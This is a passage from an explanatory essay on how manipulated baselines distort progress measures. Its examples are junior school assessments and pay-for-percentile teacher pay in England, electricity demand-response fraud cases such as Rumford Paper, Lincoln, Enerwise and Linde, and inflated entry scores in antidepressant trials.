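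FFT Education Datalab suggested two short-term fixes for England. The first was to measure progress from the age-five assessment, which would remove much of the bias but hold junior schools accountable for years before their pupils arrived. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) adds that schools with many poor pupils and few who speak another language at home would do worse on that measure. The second was to calculate value added separately for junior schools. This would remove the average difference between junior schools and other schools by definition, so it would also hide any real difference.

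The researchers' longer-term suggestion was a new test at the start of junior school, which pupils at a sample of primaries would also take. Infant schools would have no stake in the results because their pupils would already have left. But if junior schools gave the test themselves, they would have the same incentive that primaries had with the age-seven assessments, so outside testers would be needed.

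England has instead largely given up on measuring junior schools this way. The measures due in 2028 are for all-through primaries. The number of junior schools had already fallen from 1,677 in 2005 to 1,062 in 2018, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Provisional KS2 data 2018* (2018).

### Pay for percentile

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes paying teachers according to their pupils' ranks. The scheme compares each pupil with a set of similar pupils, usually matched on earlier scores, who have other teachers. All pupils take the same test at the end of the year, and a teacher's pay depends on the share of the comparison set that each of their pupils outscores.

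Ranks don't depend on the scale of the test, so nobody has to choose between raw and normalised gain. The authorities can also write an entirely new test each year, because its scores don't need to be comparable with last year's, so teachers have little reason to drill pupils on old questions. Barlevy and Neal show that under certain conditions the scheme leads teachers to put in the socially optimal amount of effort for every pupil.

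The scheme protects the final test better than the baseline. Suppose a pupil who started on 50 finishes on 62 and beats half of the others who started on 50. If the school had recorded the starting score as 40, the pupil would compete with weaker pupils and might beat 80% of them, and the teacher would earn more for the same work.

Field experiments show that teachers respond to pay based on their pupils' scores. *Pay by Design* describes a trial in 216 schools in western China that paid teachers by their class's average final score, by its average gain over the year, or by percentile. It reports that pupils did best under pay for percentile, that pupils at all levels benefited, and that teachers taught more intensively. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* describes a second trial, in which teachers earned more for improving weak pupils' results.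 Average scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, and low achievers' scores by 0.15. The ratchet effect in North Carolina was about half the size of that average rise.

These results show that paying by rank can raise achievement, but they do not test whether the baseline would stay reliable in a permanent scheme, where each year's final test would normally become the next year's baseline. A teacher who keeps the same class, or a principal who shares in the bonuses, would then have the ratchet incentive again. Forming the comparison sets from a separate test, run by people with no stake in the result, would remove the opportunity to mark pupils down, but it would not stop a teacher from holding back this year so that the class starts lower next year.

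## Manipulated baselines in electricity markets and drug trials

Teachers in England who marked seven-year-olds cautiously were exercising judgement, and nobody investigated them for fraud. But regulators have investigated companies for falsifying baselines in electricity markets, and their orders describe how the companies did it, what it cost and how much they earned. In antidepressant trials, researchers have had two people rate the same patient, which shows how much a starting score depends on who records it.

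### Paying for electricity that nobody used

On a hot afternoon, a grid operator may find it cheaper to pay a factory to use less electricity than to start another power station. Demand response programmes make such payments. The operator can read the factory's meter but, as *Design of Electricity Demand-Response Programs* explains, it can't observe how much the factory would have used otherwise. It therefore estimates that amount, usually from an average of earlier days, and pays

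price × (baseline − actual use).

Lower electricity use is the better result here, so a manipulated baseline is one that is too high. A factory that normally draws 10 megawatts (MW) is paid for 3 MW if it cuts its use to 7 MW. If it instead draws 14 MW on the days that set the baseline and then returns to 10 MW, it is paid for 4 MW without reducing its normal use.

### Two paper mills and a stadium

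In 2007, New England's grid operator set a new customer's baseline by averaging the customer's grid electricity use from 7 am to 6 pm over five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, except on days when it accepted the customer's offer to use less. Excluding those days protected honest customers from a ratchet effect, in which their own cuts would lower their baseline. But it also let a customer preserve a false baseline by making an acceptable offer every day.

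Rumford Paper ran a mill in Maine that used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it on site. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, described the case in its settlement with the company, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). An energy consultant proposed that the mill turn down its generator while the grid operator measured the mill's baseline. On each of the five measurement days, the mill's use of grid electricity jumped to 30–45 MW just before 7 am and fell to 5–10 MW just after 6 pm. The replacement electricity cost $120,000, which Rumford expected to recover within a week.

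The mill then resumed normal operation and offered a reduction almost every working day, nearly always at the lowest price the rules allowed. By February 2008 the operator had paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, including $2.8 million to Rumford. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked the consultant, whose firm received 5% of the revenue, whether the plan was legitimate.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another Maine mill, used the same method on a smaller scale. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), it cut its own generation by 3 MW shortly before each day's measurement began and restored it when the measurement ended. Lincoln spent about $10,000 doing this over five days, and the grid operator paid it $5,015 for the first day of supposed reductions. Lincoln argued that no rule defined normal operation, that its generator was unreliable and that nobody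 had warned it. FERC answered that turning the generator down only during those hours made no economic sense and had no legitimate purpose.

The market's monitoring unit had alerted FERC, which began investigating in early 2008. Rumford eventually agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and repay its $2.8 million, without admitting fraud. By then it had filed for bankruptcy, so FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, only $200,000 more than the repayment. FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return $379,016. Lincoln didn't pay, FERC went to court, and Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) turned both sums into claims on Lincoln's remaining assets and stated that the amount it would pay was unknown. Penalties imposed years later are a weak deterrent to companies that may go bankrupt before paying them.

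Enerwise Global Technologies enrolled customers in a programme run by PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Maryland. One of PJM's methods for measuring reductions in use compared a customer's use during an emergency with its use in the surrounding hours. On 24 September 2010, witnesses in Baltimore told PJM that the lights at the Camden Yards baseball stadium had come on just after PJM announced an emergency starting two hours later. There was no Orioles game that day. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise traces this to a meeting in May 2009. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them at the meeting to turn on everything they could before an event.

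The lights brought in no extra money. PJM refused to use the same-day comparison for the three emergencies of 2010, and the stadium met its commitment under another method. Enerwise had to return $20,726 over a separate problem, having registered a backup generator that the stadium couldn't reliably run alongside another one. It also agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls, without admitting a violation.

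### False reductions without extra consumption

A customer can profit from a false baseline without wasting electricity. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, describe a shipyard that draws 100 MW on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 MW for the rest of the week. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, the two heavy days set its baseline. It then gets paid for a 40 MW reduction without changing its routine.

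Chen and Kleit also studied 71 participants in the Philadelphia area in 2010 and 2011. The average baseline rose by 15%, while the area's peak demand rose by only 1% to 2%. Manipulation could explain this, but so could a change in who took part, since many small customers left during the first winter. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant only with itself, baselines still rose with experience in the programme, but the estimated effect was about a tenth as large. Experienced participants therefore plausibly inflated their baselines, but probably by less than 15%.

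Chen and Zhu, in *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, found a better way to separate real reductions in electricity use from false ones. They studied 39 steel producers in Taiwan that bid in daily auctions in 2018 and 2019. A winning firm was paid for using less electricity than its baseline, which was its average use on the last five workdays when it had lost. Nearly 30% of bids were at the maximum price, which won only in May 2018. Chen and Zhu suggest that firms were losing on purpose, since losing on a day of heavy use raises the baseline.

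The firms couldn't see their rivals' bids or the winning price, so chance largely determined whether a bid close to the cutoff won. Chen and Zhu compared electricity use on either side of the cutoff and estimated that winning reduced a firm's use by 14%. Ignoring strategic bidding would overstate the reduction by at least half, to 21% or more. This field result is the best available evidence on the size of the problem, though it covers only one industry.

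### Changing the baseline formula

Chao and DePillis (2013), in *Incentive effects of paying demand response in wholesale electricity markets*, modelled the incentive mathematically. Customers in the model use too much electricity at ordinary peak times to raise the baseline, then cut their use more than is efficient when the operator pays them to. The result also held under the other baseline designs they tried.

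In February 2008, New England's grid operator tried to stop customers from preserving old baselines by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. The aim was to accept fewer offers and so update baselines more often. Lincoln's last accepted offer came just before the change, and Rumford stopped making offers. This field evidence shows only that two known offenders stopped, not that the remaining baselines became accurate.

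A limit on how far back the baseline can reach forces a cheater to keep renewing it. Suppose *n* ordinary days set the baseline for the next *m* days of paid reductions. Using one extra unit on each ordinary day costs *n* times the retail price and later earns *m* times the reward, so inflation pays if

*m* × reward > *n* × retail price.

Linde, which makes industrial gases in Indiana, took part in a programme that looked back 45 days to set its baseline electricity use. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use would set its baseline for the following 38. From 2020 it ran some equipment only to use more electricity, and released the resulting gases into the air. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting a violation.

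If the reward equals the retail price, Linde's schedule returns about $5.40 for every dollar spent on raising the baseline. A rule requiring 20 ordinary days in every 45 would cut this to $1.25, though this figure is only a calculation and the rule has not been tested. The rule would also disadvantage honest customers, who could sell reductions on only 25 of every 45 days and whose baselines would include older days with different weather.

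Operators can correct for weather by adjusting the baseline on the day itself, but customers can then inflate it by using more electricity beforehand, as with the stadium lights. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) examines a Californian method that averages ten similar days, then scales the result up or down by at most 20% based on the customer's use shortly before the event. In the paper's example, every customer raises its use beforehand by the full 20%. This example is also a model, and it assumes that customers know an event is coming.

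### Using other customers as the baseline

Chao and DePillis propose giving each customer a fixed share of the combined baseline of many customers. If a customer's share is a thousandth, using an extra 1 MW raises its own baseline by only 0.001 MW. In their model, this greatly weakens or removes the incentive to inflate the baseline. But a fixed share becomes unfair when one customer's needs change, and a very large customer would still influence the total.

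A control group goes further by basing the estimate on customers who are not asked to cut their use. An operator could randomly choose which households to ask and use the rest as the baseline. This suits large numbers of similar households, but a steelworks has few equivalents. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) adapts synthetic control, a statistical technique, for such cases. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other customers, chosen to match the participant's past use. The participant can't change how much electricity the others use, but its own past use still affects the weights, so it may keep some influence over the estimate.

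### Self-reported and purchased baselines

The operator can also ask customers to state their own baselines and penalise them for being wrong. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) combines this with random calls. In a simplified version, a customer overstates its use by *d* kilowatt-hours. With probability *p* the operator calls on it to cut, and the lie earns *r* × *d*. Otherwise the meter exposes the error and the customer pays *k* × *d*². The expected profit from lying is

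*p* × *r* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *k* × *d*²,

which is highest when *d* = *pr* / [2(1 − *p*)*k*]. With a reward of $1 and *k* at 0.5, a customer called half the time overstates by 1 kilowatt-hour, and one called a tenth of the time by about 0.11.

A customer can also make an inflated report true by using more electricity whenever the operator doesn't call. This is presumably why a harsher penalty in the paper's full model can't reduce inflation below a certain level, and why the operator must also keep calls infrequent, which is practical only with enough customers to share them. The penalty also affects honest customers whose needs are hard to predict, and the paper considers leaving small errors unpunished.

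Contracts don't guarantee that customers will report their normal electricity use honestly. *Optimal Contract Design for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2019) models a customer who receives a payment for using less electricity and a share of the profit. In the model, some customers overstate their normal use, while others understate it because a larger profit share makes up for the smaller payment.

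A contracted baseline works better if the customer has to buy it. Suppose a factory buys 10 MW in advance, uses 7 and sells 3 back at the current price. To claim normal use of 14 MW, it would have to pay for 14. The factory may still buy too much because it expects the price to rise, but it bears the loss if the price falls. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, similarly proposes that flexible customers bid to buy electricity in the wholesale market, which would remove the need to pay for reductions from a baseline. This is still a recommendation, and NREL presents its benefits as a hypothesis.

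### Patients who look sicker on the first day

Antidepressant trials usually admit only people whose depression meets a minimum severity. Site staff often measure severity with the Hamilton scale, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. Sponsors commonly pay sites for each patient enrolled, so if the minimum score is 20, a rater has a reason to record 20 for someone who should score 16. Patients who hope for treatment may also emphasise their symptoms.

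After admission, nobody has a reason to inflate the score, so the excess fades from later ratings whether the patient takes the drug or a placebo. This drop looks like improvement. It adds to regression to the mean, which would lower the scores even if every rater were honest. The table shows two patients whose scores at entry were recorded as 20 but should have been 16.

| | Placebo patient | Drug patient | Difference |
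|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Improvement from 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Improvement from 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Score at least halved, starting from 16 | No | Yes | |
| Score at least halved, starting from 20 | Yes | Yes | |

Raters record the first score before they know who will get the drug, so random assignment spreads the excess about equally between the groups. The excess cancels out when the groups' average improvements are compared, but it remains in each group's own before-and-after change. That change is 4 points too large for both patients. Anyone who reports the drug group's improvement alone, or compares it with that of a placebo group from another trial, includes the drug group's excess in the result.

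Randomisation protects some comparisons between groups better than others. Many trials count a patient as a responder if their score falls by at least half. In the table, the false baseline turns the placebo patient into a responder and hides the drug's advantage on that measure. Inflating baseline scores also lets people with milder depression into the trial, and they have less room to improve. If the drug helps them less, the trial will underestimate its effect on the patients it was meant to recruit.

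### Raters who don't need to fill the trial

In 1999, DeBrota and colleagues presented a comparison of clinicians' Hamilton ratings with ratings that a computer collected from the same patients by telephone. The clinicians' scores were higher before randomisation, when clinicians had a reason to get patients into the trial, and the two sets converged afterwards.

Kobak and colleagues published a more detailed comparison from a two-centre depression trial in 2010. A site rater and a remote rater, who worked by video link, each interviewed the patients at the start, a week later and at the end, without seeing each other's scores. Patients needed a site score above 17 to enter, but the remote raters gave 35% of those admitted a score below 17. In the placebo group, site raters recorded an average improvement of 7.5 points and classed 28% of patients as responders, while remote raters recorded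 3.2 points and 14%.

Regression to the mean explains some of this gap, because only the site raters' scores decided who entered the trial. But selecting on those scores should inflate only the first one, and the site raters' scores were still higher a week later. The difference was gone by the end of the trial, so the site raters didn't simply score higher throughout. They may have kept the second score consistent with the first. This field result shows that remote raters change who enters a trial and how much the placebo group seems to improve, but it doesn't show that they make a working drug easier to detect.

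Hiding the treatment from raters prevents that knowledge from biasing their judgement of its effect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reported in 2013 that, across 16 trials with both blinded and unblinded raters, the unblinded raters exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68% on average. But a blinded rater can still inflate the baseline score, which is recorded before treatment begins. Preventing that requires a rater who has no stake in enrolment or doesn't know that the interview determines it.

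Sponsors can also keep the minimum score secret from the sites, or use one scale for admission and another to measure improvement. These measures cost less but have less direct evidence behind them. A site that doesn't know the minimum can still score everyone high, and a rater who exaggerates on one scale may well exaggerate on the other during the same visit.
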